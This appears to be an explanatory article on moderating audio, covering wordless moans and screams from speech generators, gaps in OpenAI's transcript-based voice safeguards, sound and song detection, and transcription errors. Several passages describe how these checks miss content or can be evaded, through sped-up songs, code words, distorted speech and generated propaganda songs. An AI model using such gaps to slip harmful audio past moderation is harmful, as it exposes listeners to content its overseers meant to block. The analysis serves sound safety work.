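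## What happens when generated speech contains sexual or violent sounds without words?

A transcript-based check can miss a generated moan or scream because the transcript may be empty or contain only harmless words. OpenAI acknowledged a gap of this kind in 2024, in a footnote to its rule on erotic and violent speech. Software that analyzes the audio can find many such sounds. In one test on video soundtracks, such software correctly classified 147 of 160 recordings as pornographic or non-pornographic. But sex, pain, exercise and acting can all sound alike, so a fair decision usually also depends on the words and the setting.

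### Why speech generators can moan and scream

Speech generators learn from recordings of people, who gasp, sigh, laugh and cry while they talk, so the generators pick up some of these sounds even if nobody set out to teach them. In *NonverbalTTS*, Borisov, Spirin and Diatlova (2025) built a 17-hour dataset with ten types of wordless sound from two existing speech collections, one made from celebrity interviews. Open-source speech generators trained on it did about as well as a leading closed system in listeners' ratings and automatic tests. Seventeen hours is very little by the standards of speech research, so this ability isn't limited to large companies.

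Some developers deliberately train speech generators to make these sounds. *Toward Natural Emotional Text-To-Speech System with Fine-Grained Non-Verbal Expression Control* (2026) describes a generator built on recordings of 60 women laughing, cheering, yelling, crying and screaming. A tag in the script selects the sound, and the spelling after it sets the length. For crying, "wuu" lasts about a second, and each extra "u" adds about a fifth of a second. Some commercial products accept similar tags. These tags have legitimate uses, such as making an audiobook narrator sob or a game character scream.

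Tags also help moderators, because a text filter can find a tag for screaming in a script before the system generates any sound. But blocking the tag outright would also block horror audiobooks. A generator may also add a gasp without a tag because similar sentences in its training data included gasps. A voice assistant that produces audio directly, as GPT-4o did, may not have a script to check.

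Text-to-audio models, which generate any kind of sound from a written description, are even harder to moderate by transcript. *TTA-Bench* (2025) reports that one of them, Make-An-Audio, had a toxicity rate of 88% for sexual content and 92% for violence and self-harm. In the benchmark's gender-bias test, 75% of the clips from another model, AudioLDM, had no recognizably male or female voice, which the researchers took as a sign that it is poor at producing speech. Transcripts of such clips would give a classifier little to judge.

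### What the text classifier receives

Suppose a voice assistant is explaining Newton's laws and moans for five seconds between two sentences. Voice activity detection might drop the moan before it reaches the speech recognizer, or it might keep it, because a moan has a pitch like speech does.

| ASR output for the moan | What the text classifier receives | Probable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Two sentences about physics | Harmless |
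| A spelled-out sound, such as "mmm" | Physics, with what looks like a pause for thought | Harmless |
| A label, such as "[moan]" | Physics and the name of a sound | Depends on the classifier's training or instructions |
| Invented words | Physics and a sentence that nobody spoke | Unpredictable |

An empty result wouldn't count as a transcription error, because the assistant spoke no words during those five seconds.

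Spelled-out sounds are less predictable. For the generator with the crying tags, the speech recognizer Whisper produced a first transcription of the recordings, and the results were then checked by hand to get transcripts such as "ha ha ha". An automatic moderation system has nobody to make those corrections.

Labels are more promising, because a text classifier could use them. *WESR* (2026), a paper on recognizing words and vocal sounds together, gives the example "Help me! [scream] Someone please help!" But a recognizer can only apply labels that its developers included, and they often leave out the ones that matter most for moderation. *WESR* lists the labels in four earlier datasets, none of which has a label for moaning or screaming. For *NVV-Locator*, Cao et al. (2026) merged the labels of several datasets into a list of 26 types. Only one of the datasets had a label for moaning, and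 Cao et al. had to add screaming themselves.

Labels can also be too broad. *WESR* has separate labels for a scream, a roar and a shout, but it also has a simplified scheme that groups all three under "shout". With that scheme, a cry of terror and a goal celebration could look identical in the transcript. Even a precise label such as "[moan]" would not distinguish a sexual moan from one caused by illness.

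### OpenAI's rule for GPT-4o

OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech from GPT-4o because it "may be more evocative or harmful than the same context in text." The company ran its text moderation model over a transcript of the user's request and blocked the response if the request contained erotic or violent language.

This check can stop a response before the user hears any of it, but it can only predict what the model will produce. It might allow a request for a ghost story because the request contains no violent language, even though a lively telling might include a scream. It could also block a sober answer to a question about how a murder trial ended.

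OpenAI also checked the replies, but again only by transcript, so neither check examined their sound for moans or screams.

In a footnote to the web version of the GPT-4o card, OpenAI writes that the measures "were not designed to include nonverbal vocalizations or other sound effects". The footnote gives an erotic moan, a violent scream and gunshots as examples. The PDF version lacks this footnote in its section on the rule, so its readers could assume that a restriction on violent speech covered screams.

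The footnote doesn't show that GPT-4o often made these sounds. OpenAI adds that there is "some evidence" that the model refuses requests for sound effects in general, which would prevent some of the sounds that transcripts miss. But the company gives no refusal rate, and refusing requests doesn't prevent the model from making sounds that nobody requested.

OpenAI's reason for the rule seems to apply to wordless sounds at least as strongly as to speech. If hearing an erotic sentence is more evocative than reading it, the lack of words hardly makes a moan less evocative. The company probably left such sounds out because its existing moderation model worked on text, not because it thought them harmless. It was able to inspect generated audio, since it built checks for music and for deviations from the assistant's preset voice. But moans are harder to detect than deviations from a preset voice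 because there is no single reference recording to compare them with.

The safety tests had the same limitation. In the web version's appendix, GPT-4o's spoken replies score 0.98 for avoiding unsafe sexual content involving minors and 0.99 for avoiding illegal sexual content. OpenAI calculated these scores from transcripts, so a reply with acceptable words and a sexual sound would have counted as safe.

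The 2026 card for GPT-Live doesn't show whether the gap remains. Early testing led OpenAI to make sexual content one of its priorities, and the company says it added some safeguards specifically for voice. These may include a detector for sexual sounds, but the card doesn't describe one or mention moans or screams. The smaller model, GPT-Live-1 mini, scored 0.95 on real users' difficult prompts about sexual content, compared with 0.97 for its predecessor, a difference OpenAI calls statistically insignificant. The card doesn't specify whether the graders judged the sound of the replies as well as the words.

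GPT-Live's design could also make wordless sounds easier to miss. A brief moan, like a quick "mm hmm", might never become one of the messages that some of OpenAI's safety checks use. Blocking every wordless sound wouldn't be sensible, because a voice that never laughed or murmured agreement would be tiresome to talk to.

### Rules written for words

Better detection won't help if the rules don't cover the sounds. *AudioGuard* (2026), which proposes a safety system for audio, argues that existing audio guardrails often inherit rules that were designed for text and fit non-speech sounds badly. A model could detect a moan and still let it through because the rule bans only sexual language.

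The operator of a general-purpose assistant could ban sexual vocalizations altogether, and few users would miss them. An adult companion app that allows erotic conversation can't do this without banning much of what its customers want. Its rule would have to depend on the user's age, how old the voice sounds, what the user agreed to and whether the voice belongs to a real person.

Companies that sell speech generation have a different problem, because they may not know where a customer will use the audio. A horror studio and a stalker could request the same scream. The company usually does know which voice the customer chose, which is especially important for clones. If someone clones a woman's voice without her permission and makes it moan, the result is a sexual fake of her, even if the transcript is empty. Verifying her consent before creating the clone would prevent this without analyzing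 the moans.

### What a detector can measure in the sound

Sound-event detectors use patterns in how a sound's energy changes over time and across frequencies. The loudness of a scream fluctuates roughly 30 to 150 times a second, which makes it sound harsh. In ordinary speech, loudness changes mainly with the syllables, at around four or five a second. Software can measure how much of a recording's loudness fluctuation falls in the faster range, but this isn't conclusive, because some alarms and singing styles have a similar roughness.

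Sexual moaning often repeats, with the pitch rising and falling in similar curves. *Automatic Classification of X-rated Videos using Obscene Sound Analysis* (2011) used this to classify videos. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize short clips of sexual moans and screams, then calculated a harmful rate for each video:

harmful rate = clips classified as obscene / all clips in the video.

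The method had a precision of 97% and a recall of 84%. It works well for a video with moaning throughout, but it would be poor at finding one moan in a long conversation. If software divided a ten-minute conversation into 60 clips and only one contained a moan, the harmful rate would be under 2%.

Lovenia, Lestari and Frieske (2022), in *What Did I Just Hear?*, used neural networks instead. They cut the soundtracks of 399 pornographic and 400 other videos into overlapping segments of 20 or 60 seconds, then tried two ways of representing the sound. One was a compact summary of its frequencies that is common in speech recognition. The other recorded the energy in 26 frequency bands, which preserves more of the high and low frequencies that matter for moans and other sounds outside normal speech.

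The best network, which used the 26 bands and 60-second segments, had an F1 of 94.9% on segments and 92.0% on whole recordings. With the compact summary, the same network had an F1 of 93.9% on segments, so the representation made little difference.

The network misclassified 13 of the 160 recordings in the test set. Lovenia and colleagues don't report how many of those errors were false alarms, but the F1 makes it possible to work this out. If the set had 80 recordings of each kind, and the network caught 75 of the pornographic ones, it missed 5 and must have wrongly flagged 8 of the others:

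F1 = (2 × 75) / (2 × 75 + 8 + 5) ≈ 92.0%.

Recall is about 94%, and the false alarm rate is 10%. If 1% of a platform's recordings were pornographic, these rates would produce about 9 correct flags and 99 wrong ones per 1,000 recordings.

The test was also an imperfect measure of how well the network detects moans, because each segment took its label from the whole video. A minute of dialogue in a pornographic film therefore counted as pornographic. The network may have learned partly from the recording quality, background music or acting common in such films. Some of the pornographic recordings it missed contained few sexual sounds and consisted mostly of noises such as thunder or running water. In others, music or continuous noise covered parts of the recording.

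A voice assistant would be easier to check in some ways, because its operator has clean audio without music. But the check would have to be much faster. GPT-4o could start replying within a third of a second, and a detector that needed 20 seconds of sound couldn't stop a five-second moan. Shortening the segments from 60 to 20 seconds reduced the best network's F1 by only about one point, but Lovenia and colleagues didn't test generated voices or segments of one or two seconds.

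Neither TikTok's gain on sexual content nor ToxiAlert's high score in that category measures moan detection, because neither test isolated wordless sounds.

### Detecting screams

Most research on scream detection is about safety in physical places. *Scream Detection in Heavy Metal Music* (2022) lists earlier work on screams in city streets, subway trains and homes. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) describes several earlier scream detectors as highly accurate, but describes an earlier system for recognizing fear in speech as too inaccurate to be useful for detecting distress. This suggests that detecting a scream is easier than working out what the person feels.

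High accuracy in those settings doesn't mean that a detector would be good at moderation. If someone screams on a subway platform at night, there is a fair chance that they need help, whereas nearly every scream in a horror game is part of the entertainment. A detector could find every scream in both places and still be useful only on the platform.

A detector's measured precision also depends on how common screams are in the test recordings. *Real-Time Scream Detection and Position Estimation for Worker Safety in Construction Sites* (2024) used 6,621 audio files, of which 2,445 (37%) were screams. Screams are far rarer in normal conversation, so a detector's precision would be lower in practice.

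Safety systems can also gather context that a moderation system may lack. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* describes an earlier detector that used two statistical models, one to separate screams from noise and the other to separate gunshots from noise. The detector then used an array of microphones to locate the sound and point a camera at it. The camera could show whether someone was under attack or just excited. A voice chat platform can't check a sound this way because it has no camera in the player's home, and few people would want it to have one.

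### The same sound in different circumstances

Harmless sounds can easily resemble sexual ones. Lovenia and colleagues' network wrongly flagged sighs and heavy breathing after exercise, along with ticking clocks and clapping hands, which have a similar regular rhythm. Their non-pornographic videos mostly contained music and speech, with some babies' cries and cheering crowds. A collection of tennis matches, workout videos and births would probably have produced more false alarms.

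Even a perfect description of a sound may leave its meaning uncertain. A woman in labor and an actor in a horror film can both scream as if in extreme pain, and heavy metal singers scream deliberately. Ba and colleagues list moaning and ASMR-like sounds as ways to convey explicit content without words, but many people play ASMR recordings, which feature soft sounds such as whispering and tapping, to help them fall asleep.

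The words around an ambiguous sound can often clarify what it is. "Push, you're nearly there" makes childbirth likely, and "forty-love" makes tennis likely. Transcripts and acoustic detectors are therefore more useful together than alone. In the physics example, neither the explanation nor the moan would be conclusive by itself, but an assistant has no good reason to combine them.

It also matters whether a person made the sound. Someone who screams during a live call may be in danger, and muting them could be a serious mistake. When a speech generator produces a scream, nobody is in pain, so any harm comes from how the sound affects the listener, what it depicts or how someone uses it.

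| Sound | Circumstances | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Generated scream | An adult is listening to a horror story they chose | Allow it |
| Generated scream | An assistant is helping a child with homework | Stop the audio and investigate the fault |
| Real scream | Two people are on a live call | Check whether someone needs help |
| Generated moan | An adult uses a companion app that permits sexual content, and the voice is clearly adult | Allow it |
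| Generated moan | The voice is a clone of someone who didn't consent | Block it |
| Generated moan | The voice sounds like a child's | Block it and review the account or the fault |

A system can't make these decisions from the audio alone. It may also need the conversation so far, the user's request, the age on the account, the source of the voice and the product's rules. Most operators already have some of this information, so they could improve their decisions without a better detector. If this context is missing, they could set a higher threshold for punishing a user than for interrupting generated audio.

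### When the voice sounds like a child's

Sexual sounds in a childlike voice are the most serious of these cases, and a transcript is especially unhelpful for detecting them. The vocabulary and subject of ordinary speech can give clues to the speaker's age, but a moan has neither. Acoustic estimates of age are also likely to be less reliable, because people often raise their pitch when they cry out. An adult's scream can be higher than a child's normal speaking voice, so pitch alone would be a poor test of age.

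Whether such audio is illegal depends on the country. US federal law defines child pornography as a visual depiction, so a sound recording without images falls outside that definition, though it can still break obscenity law. Canada's Criminal Code expressly covers some audio recordings that describe or represent sexual activity with a person under 18. If the voice is generated, a court might also have to decide whether the recording represents a child. Surrounding material, such as a script that gives the character's age as twelve, could settle this.

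Even before the law answers these questions, a company can refuse to generate sexual sounds in any voice that listeners might take for a child's, whatever age the customer claims for the character. This would rule out some adult voices, but the customer could choose another. The same rule would be much harsher for recordings of real people, since a platform could accuse an adult of a serious crime because of how they naturally sound. For those recordings, a childlike voice is a reason for a trained person to review the case urgently, using whatever evidence of age the platform has.

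## Which harms lie in background sounds and music?

A transcript can leave out gunfire in the background of a call, an animal noise made as a racist insult or the tune of an extremist song, and it often garbles sung words. Other software can recognize types of sound or find copies of a known recording, but neither technique shows what someone meant by playing a sound. Hateful music can also stay online even when its words are clear. Geboers and Bösch (2025) found in *Malicious earworms and useful memes* that 86% of TikTok posts using a song about killing immigrants were still up about three months later.

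### Events around the speaker

Suppose a woman asks a voice assistant to set an alarm for seven. Behind her, something thuds, a glass breaks and a child starts to cry. The transcript contains only the request. Someone in the room may need help, even though none of these sounds violates a rule and the company may have nobody to punish.

Background sound can also show that a conversation isn't private. If a user asks an assistant to read out a medical test result, a cough from across the room means that someone else may hear the answer. The transcript of the request is the same whether or not the user is alone. The audio doesn't reveal a silent bystander either, so the assistant may still have to ask whether anyone else is present.

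Most alarming sounds have an ordinary explanation. The sound of breaking glass may come from a television, and if a player uses loudspeakers instead of headphones, the microphone can pick up gunfire from a shooting game all evening.

Many phones and calling apps suppress background noise before they transmit a call. This makes speech easier to understand, but it may remove sounds such as breaking glass before any moderation system receives the audio. In that case, an audio classifier on the company's servers would miss them too, so the detector would have to run on the user's device, before the noise suppression.

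### How software recognizes a gunshot

Sound-event detection starts by turning the recording into a spectrogram. Software cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, commonly about 25 milliseconds long with a new one every 10 milliseconds, and measures each frame's energy in, for example, 64 frequency bands. Ten seconds of sound becomes a grid of about 1,000 columns and 64 rows. A gunshot appears as a sudden vertical stripe because it has energy at many frequencies at once. A smoke alarm appears as a series of short horizontal bars at a high frequency.

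An encoder, usually a neural network that has learned from labeled sounds, then turns each stretch of the grid into a list of numbers describing its pattern. A final layer uses the list to calculate a raw score z for each class of sound, and converts it to a value between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A raw score of 2 becomes 0.88, and a raw score of −3 becomes 0.05. The software calculates p separately for each class, so speech and gunfire can both score highly at the same moment. It repeats the calculation along the recording, which gives each class a curve over time. Where the gunshot curve rises above a set threshold, the software reports a gunshot, for example from 3.2 to 3.6 seconds.

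Slamming doors, fireworks and popping balloons can produce a similar stripe. If a detector wrongly reported a gunshot in one of every 1,000 harmless seconds, it would raise 3.6 false alarms an hour, or about 4 million a day across the 1.1 million hours of voice chat that Roblox carries daily. An operator can reduce false detections of smoke alarms by requiring the sound to continue for several seconds, but a gunshot is too short for this to work.

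Companies' published moderation tests reveal little about real error rates. TikTok trained its audio model partly on 200,000 hours of labeled recordings, with tasks that included summarizing sound events, but Ye and colleagues didn't separately test how well it recognized those events. They suggest only that background noise, along with tone and loudness, may have contributed to the model's small gain on violent content.

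### Sounds used as messages

People also make or play sounds because of what they stand for. Football crowds have aimed monkey noises at Black players. Someone in a voice chat could answer a rival's message with a recording of gunfire, which might be a threat or just part of the game. A sound-event detector could label these sounds "monkey" and "gunshot", but it would give the same labels to a nature program and an action film. A moderator would also need to know who the target was and what had happened before.

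*Sonic Contagion and the Typologies of Hate on TikTok* (Huether, 2026) describes a video in which a user watches a post showing the Liberty Bell, a shell and a Black man eating watermelon. The user says "well, well, well", a phrase that some online groups use as a racist joke, and tries to type it as a comment, but TikTok warns them about it. The user then says "Get back to work!" and a whip cracks. According to Huether, the audio remained available for reuse.

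A transcript would leave out the whip crack, which turns an ordinary order into a reference to slavery. But the phrase that drew the warning was also spoken aloud, so TikTok's text filter might have caught it in an accurate transcript too. The example therefore suggests that TikTok treated typed and spoken words differently, more than it suggests that no transcript could have helped.

Huether also reported numerous hateful sounds to TikTok and writes that TikTok removed none of them. She doesn't say how many she reported, and some of her examples would be hard for any moderator to judge. In one, someone edited an interview with a Muslim political candidate to add comic "oom-pah" music at the point where he objected to "caricatures" of his views. The music mocks him, but political satire often mocks politicians of every religion, and many platforms would want to allow it.

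Ordinary pop songs can also become extremist signals. ISD, an extremism research group, describes white supremacists setting slideshows of twentieth-century fascists to "Little Dark Age" by MGMT, usually without any explicit text. The song has nothing to do with fascism, so banning it would mostly affect people who like it. The pictures in these posts are much better evidence of extremism than the sound.

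### A song without its words

Geboers and Bösch studied a German song whose lyrics call for killing people of Turkish descent. TikTok users posted only its wordless techno introduction and asked whether viewers knew what came next. People who knew the song would understand the reference, but a perfect transcript of the post would contain nothing hateful.

The researchers collected posts in late August 2024 and checked in early October and early December whether they were still online. For comparison, they followed a second song, which has audible lyrics about killing immigrants.

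| Posts | Still online in October | Still online in December |
|---|---|---|
| Wordless introduction, with coded images only (65 posts) | 85% | 75% |
| Wordless introduction, with hateful text (38 posts) | 66% | 53% |
| Song with hateful lyrics, all posts | 89% | 86% |
| Song with hateful lyrics, only posts that also had hateful text | 65% | 59% |

Posts with hateful text disappeared more often in both cases, while hateful lyrics alone seem to have made little difference. This is consistent with TikTok's moderation relying mainly on written text, but Geboers and Bösch couldn't tell whether TikTok or the users had removed the posts. People who write hateful captions may also be more likely to lose their accounts for other reasons.

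The figures cover only two songs in 2024. TikTok has since named audio trends in its rules as a possible form of coded hate, and Ye and colleagues report that their audio model is now in use, so TikTok's current record may be better.

Stricter enforcement, such as suspending everyone who uses a sound, could punish many people who don't know what it means. Posts with the wordless introduction often showed a brand of East German motorbike that had become popular with supporters of the far-right party AfD. In related research on another far-right sound, Geboers and colleagues sampled 36 accounts that had posted similar motorbike videos. Only three were clearly fascist, and many of the others probably belonged to people who just liked motorbikes.

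TikTok has also silenced music that seems harmless. Huether describes a sea shanty expressing solidarity with Palestinians that went viral again after the attacks of October 7, 2023. TikTok then removed its audio, which she calls algorithmic censorship. TikTok stated only that the sound wasn't available, so a copyright claim or some other reason is also possible.

### How fingerprinting finds a copy

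A platform that already has a recording of a banned song can use audio fingerprinting to search for copies without understanding the lyrics. This method, which the song-recognition app Shazam made popular, also starts with a spectrogram. It keeps only the landmarks, which are points with more energy than everything around them. Talking or traffic noise adds other points but usually leaves many of the strongest ones in place.

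The software then pairs each landmark with several that follow it. It combines the two frequencies and the time between them into a short code, called a hash:

hash = (f₁, f₂, t₂ − t₁).

One hash might represent a peak at 1,000 Hz followed 0.40 seconds later by another at 1,500 Hz. The database stores each hash with the song's name and the time at which the pair of peaks occurs.

When someone uploads a clip, the software calculates its hashes in the same way and looks them up. A few will match the wrong songs by chance, so the software also compares when each matching hash occurs in the clip and in the song. If the clip begins one minute into a banned song, a hash at 2 seconds in the clip will match one at 62 seconds in the song, and a hash at 5 seconds will match one at 65. Chance matches have scattered time differences, so many matches with the same difference are strong evidence of a copy.

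This precision is also the method's main weakness. If someone speeds up the song by 10%, the example hash changes to 1,100 Hz, 1,650 Hz and 0.36 seconds, and no longer matches. A developer can allow for this by storing faster and slower versions, or by using the ratio of the two frequencies, which stays at 1.5. Geboers and Bösch found many sped-up, slowed and distorted versions of songs in far-right TikTok posts. They suspect that some users hoped to avoid moderation this way, but they didn't test whether it worked.

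A new performance is harder to match, because the singer's timing and the sound of the instruments change the landmarks even if the tune and words stay the same. A newly generated song has no entry in the database. Once moderators identify it, the platform can add its fingerprint and find later copies, but someone can reuse the prompt to generate a version with different landmarks.

Software that matches melodies instead of recordings would find more cover versions, but it could also confuse a hateful song with a harmless one. In the TikTok research, for example, the song about killing immigrants uses the refrain of a 1970s German hit, and an AfD fan account with 111,000 followers had posted a performance of the harmless original. A transcript of the lyrics would be more useful than the tune for telling the two songs apart.

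Even an exact match doesn't show why someone used a recording. Geboers and Bösch found an anti-fascist account that used a fascist song to taunt fascists. A news report that plays an extremist anthem would also match the anthem's fingerprint. Automatic removal is easier to justify for recordings that a platform bans in nearly every context. For other recordings, a match is a reason to look at the post.

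TikTok's design makes it especially important to find copies. Users can reuse the sound from another person's post, and a re-uploaded recording gets its own entry as an "original sound". Removing one entry leaves the others available. ISD's *The original sounds of terrorist leaders* describes a speech by Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led al-Qaeda in Iraq, that served as the sound for five other videos. Such recordings could remain under innocuous titles after the original video was gone. Fingerprinting should find known recordings like these if the platform has reference copies and checks its sounds against them.

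### OpenAI's filter for music

Fingerprinting works well for copyright enforcement because copyright holders can supply reference recordings. It is less useful when a voice assistant sings a copyrighted song in its own voice, because the new performance may not match any recording. A transcript might show the copied lyrics, but it wouldn't capture a hummed tune.

OpenAI built filters for GPT-4o to "detect and block outputs containing music", so it didn't have to identify individual songs. It also trained the model to refuse requests for copyrighted material, adapted some of its text filters to audio conversations and, in a limited early release, told the model not to sing at all. The music filters don't depend on words, though OpenAI doesn't explain how they work. Blocking all music is simpler than deciding who owns it, but it also stops an assistant from singing an old lullaby to a child.

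OpenAI presented the filters as protection against copyright infringement, not against hateful music. They might have blocked an extremist anthem if the model hummed it, but they wouldn't have applied to one that a user played to the model. OpenAI said it would track how well its copyright measures worked, but gave no error rates for the filters at launch.

In the GPT-Live card, OpenAI doesn't mention a music filter or a replacement for one, though the old filters may still be running.

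### Hateful songs and generated music

Song lyrics are harder to transcribe than speech. Singers stretch vowels and shift the stress to fit the tune, and drums and guitars can cover the consonants that distinguish one word from another. Software can try to separate the voice from the instruments before transcribing it, but this takes extra computing and can distort the voice. If the speech recognizer transcribes a slur as nonsense, the text classifier can't detect it.

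Companies that generate songs from text can avoid this problem by checking the written lyrics before generating the song. But a word that looks harmless in writing can still sound like a slur when sung. Lopes (2024) warned in *Melodies of Malice* that the song generators Suno and Udio had made it much easier for extremists to produce hateful music.

Cybernews' *AI war propaganda racks up millions of plays on streaming platforms* reports that Terrecon, a Ukrainian research group, later tested both generators by making two Russian-language songs that glorified the war and called for violence against Ukrainians. According to Terrecon, Udio accepted an openly propagandistic prompt without restrictions, while Suno changed some of the words but kept the meaning. The group uploaded the songs to YouTube and SoundCloud, where they stayed for weeks. A music distributor then helped it place them on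 Deezer and Spotify.

The songs were new, so fingerprinting couldn't have identified them. But Terrecon had referred to Russian war propaganda in the songs' descriptions, so the platforms could have found grounds for review without analyzing the sound. Two violent generated songs got through, but the test doesn't show that garbled lyrics or missing music were the reason. YouTube said it would review the findings, and SoundCloud didn't respond to Cybernews.

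Terrecon also identified 981 tracks that it suspected were AI-generated Russian war propaganda. The 608 with public play counts had almost 87 million plays in total, though most had relatively few. These figures don't measure how often moderation failed, because a song can praise an army without breaking a platform's rules.

Some music gets past even simple text checks. FDD (2026), a memo from a US policy institute about terrorist content on SoundCloud, describes users writing "7amas" instead of "Hamas" to avoid keyword searches. A limited search also found terrorist content on Spotify, Apple Music and several other services. Better keyword matching would be an easier first step for such tracks than a model that analyzes their sound.

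Detecting that a song is AI-generated is a different task from detecting hate in it. Engadget's *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* (2026) reports that Spotify looks for low-quality generated music using metadata, upload patterns, user feedback and outside detection tools. Spotify acknowledges that those tools are limited and expects detection to get harder as generators improve. Upload patterns may expose an account that posts thousands of tracks but are unlikely to reveal one hateful song from a new user.

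Platforms may also allow a song whose content they fully understand. In November 2025, an AI-generated Dutch song against housing asylum seekers rose high in Spotify's Dutch chart. NL Times' *Dutch extreme right anti-refugee anthem removed from Spotify, YouTube* quotes lyrics complaining of "people who don't belong here". The platforms had said the song didn't break their rules, according to Brussels Signal's *Dutch AI-created anti-migrant song vanishes from Spotify after going viral* (2025). When the song disappeared, its creator claimed someone had hacked his accounts, and Spotify didn't confirm that it had removed the song. Better audio analysis wouldn't have changed the platforms' original decision, because the dispute was about what their rules should allow.

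## How do transcription errors create further blind spots?

Transcription errors can hide a slur from the text classifier, turn a harmless word into an insult or add a sentence that nobody spoke. Some speakers get far more of these errors than others. For example, TikTok's audio model had an error rate of about 5% in Italian and 46% in Arabic. Better transcription would prevent some wrong moderation decisions, but probably fewer than you would expect from the error rates. When Meta researchers corrected transcripts by hand, their text classifiers improved only slightly.

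### One wrong word in twenty

Suppose someone says, "I am not going to hurt you or your brother, so please stop calling me every night about the money." The sentence has 20 words. If the recognizer drops "not", the word error rate is

WER = (0 + 1 + 0) / 20 = 5%.

If a speech recognizer drops one word from a 20-word sentence, the word error rate (WER) is 5%, which is a good score, but the effect on moderation depends on the word. Losing "not" can turn a harmless sentence into a threat, and a text classifier that would have passed the original could block the transcript. If the recognizer drops "the" instead, the verdict should stay the same. A simple list of banned words would give the same verdict for the original and both transcripts, so a lost "not" mainly misleads classifiers that are good enough to account for negation.

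*SITAR* (2026), which proposes an alternative to word error rate (WER), gives similar examples about flights and meetings. Deleting "not" always adds 5.3% to WER, whether it reverses the speaker's choice of flight or only the reason for it. A common automatic measure of similarity in meaning still gives the damaged transcripts scores between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1.

Lost negations also seem to do more damage than most other errors in practice. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (2026) studied voice agents, which carry out spoken requests. The agent took the wrong action in 20 of 42 cases when the transcript had an error in a negation, compared with 19 of 201 when the error was in a function word such as "the". Some transcripts had several errors, so the negation may not have caused all 20 failures. Different words would matter in moderation, where a slur or a speaker's age could decide the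 verdict.

Many transcription errors are harmless. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) estimates that 53% to 68% of the error left in its transcripts doesn't change the meaning. But it measures meaning by comparing numerical representations of the transcribed sentence and the correct one. If these representations are as insensitive to a missing "not" as the measure in *SITAR*, the estimate counts some serious errors as harmless.

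### Slurs that disappear and insults that appear

Speech recognizers can make more errors on the words that make speech hateful than on speech overall. An, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection*, had ten people read out 300 sentences, some of them hateful. A version of OpenAI's Whisper had a word error rate of 17.5% overall but 30.3% on the words that annotators had marked as evidence of hate. For example, it transcribed one ethnic slur as "cake".

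Despite these errors, a text classifier using the transcripts still sorted up to 77% of the recordings correctly, compared with 71% for a classifier that used the audio directly. Hateful sentences often contain more than one clue, so the text classifier presumably didn't need all of them. The audio classifier was better at finding the hateful passage within a recording, which would matter to a platform that wanted to mute only that passage.

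The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the audio classifier. An and colleagues trained it only on synthetic voices, and the sentences came from written posts that volunteers read aloud in quiet rooms. The volunteers' delivery probably gave little extra information about whether a sentence was hateful.

The opposite mistake makes innocent speech look offensive. Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022), in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, collected Google's and Amazon's transcripts of about 7,000 videos from popular children's channels, in which "crab" became "crap" and advice to be "strong and brave like Heracles" became advice to be "strong and rape". A word filter would flag both videos. A classifier that used the whole sentence might work out from the description of a stretchy green toy that "crap" should be "crab".

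The number of such errors depended heavily on the recognizer. For 1,437 videos from the channel Ryan's World, Amazon's transcripts contained 383 highly inappropriate words and Google's contained 9. Ramesh and colleagues didn't check every one against the audio, but probably few of them were actually spoken, since the videos are for young children. Google's software may have been more accurate, or it may have been less likely to output offensive words in general, in which case it would also miss real swearing.

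Ramesh and colleagues showed that a language model could correct some transcription errors by choosing a word that fitted the sentence better. This works well when the transcript of a toy review has "crap" in place of "crab". But if a player really did call a teammate's plan "crap", the same method could replace the insult with "craft".

### Recognizers that tidy up speech

Many recognizers are biased toward likely words. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) describes a recording that ends before a Dutch child finishes the word "blazen" (to blow), but the recognizer wrote the whole word. The same bias could remove a code word from a transcript. Some people say "unalive" instead of "kill" to avoid filters, and a recognizer without "unalive" in its vocabulary might write "alive".

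Other transcription errors make speech conform to the conventions of written language. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (2025) found that the most common errors included writing "going to" for "gonna" and leaving out filler words and repeated restarts. Few of these would change a moderation decision, and standard spelling may even help a classifier trained on written text. But if a man says "I'll k–, I'll see you tomorrow", deleting the false start removes the part that sounds like a threat.

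Some transcription software also rewrites sentences. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of eleven recognizers, found that clean-up settings produced the message the speaker meant instead of every word they said. These settings are useful for dictating an email, but an operator would be wise to turn them off before moderating speech.

A recognizer can also censor words deliberately. *LLMs-Integrated Automatic Hate Speech Recognition Using Controllable Text Generation Models* (2026) proposes one that transcribes hateful speech and masks the offensive words in a single step. Its training data included harmless sentences with hate-related words, which made the masking less accurate. A text classifier run on the masked transcript could detect that someone had used a forbidden word but might not be able to distinguish a swear word from a racial slur.

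### Speech that never reaches the transcript

When two people talk at once, a speech recognizer may leave out the quieter person's words. In a game, it could miss one player's threat while a teammate is giving instructions, and the transcript would still look complete.

Whispering can have the same effect. Some of the eleven recognizers in *Beyond Word Error Rate* left out a large share of whispered words that others transcribed, and the pattern largely held for 107 additional speakers. For Whisper, much of the result depended on how the app detected speech and dropped audio before recognition. An operator who tested only the recognizer, using complete recordings, would miss this problem.

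*Back to Basics* (2026) points out that voice apps can also cut off the beginning or end of a sentence because of network delays, interruptions or overly aggressive speech detection. If the app cuts "I'd never hurt you" to "hurt you", even a perfect recognizer will produce a misleading transcript.

People who want to avoid moderation can also distort their speech on purpose, so that listeners understand it but the recognizer doesn't.

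### Text invented over silence and noise

Whisper sometimes outputs fluent sentences when nobody is speaking. It includes a language model that generates text to match the sound, and this model tends to produce something plausible, such as "thank you for watching", even when the sound contains little evidence of any words.

The best-known evidence is from 2024, when Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection, through Whisper. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026). Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied false authority. Invented text was more common for speakers with longer pauses, which can result from aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke.

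Together, these rates imply that about four in every 1,000 transcripts contain harmful invented text. A platform with 100,000 voice messages a day would get about 380 such transcripts daily. The true number would probably be lower, because most users pause less than people with aphasia, and much of the invented text wouldn't break a platform's rules. But even a few dozen a day would be a serious problem if the platform suspended accounts automatically.

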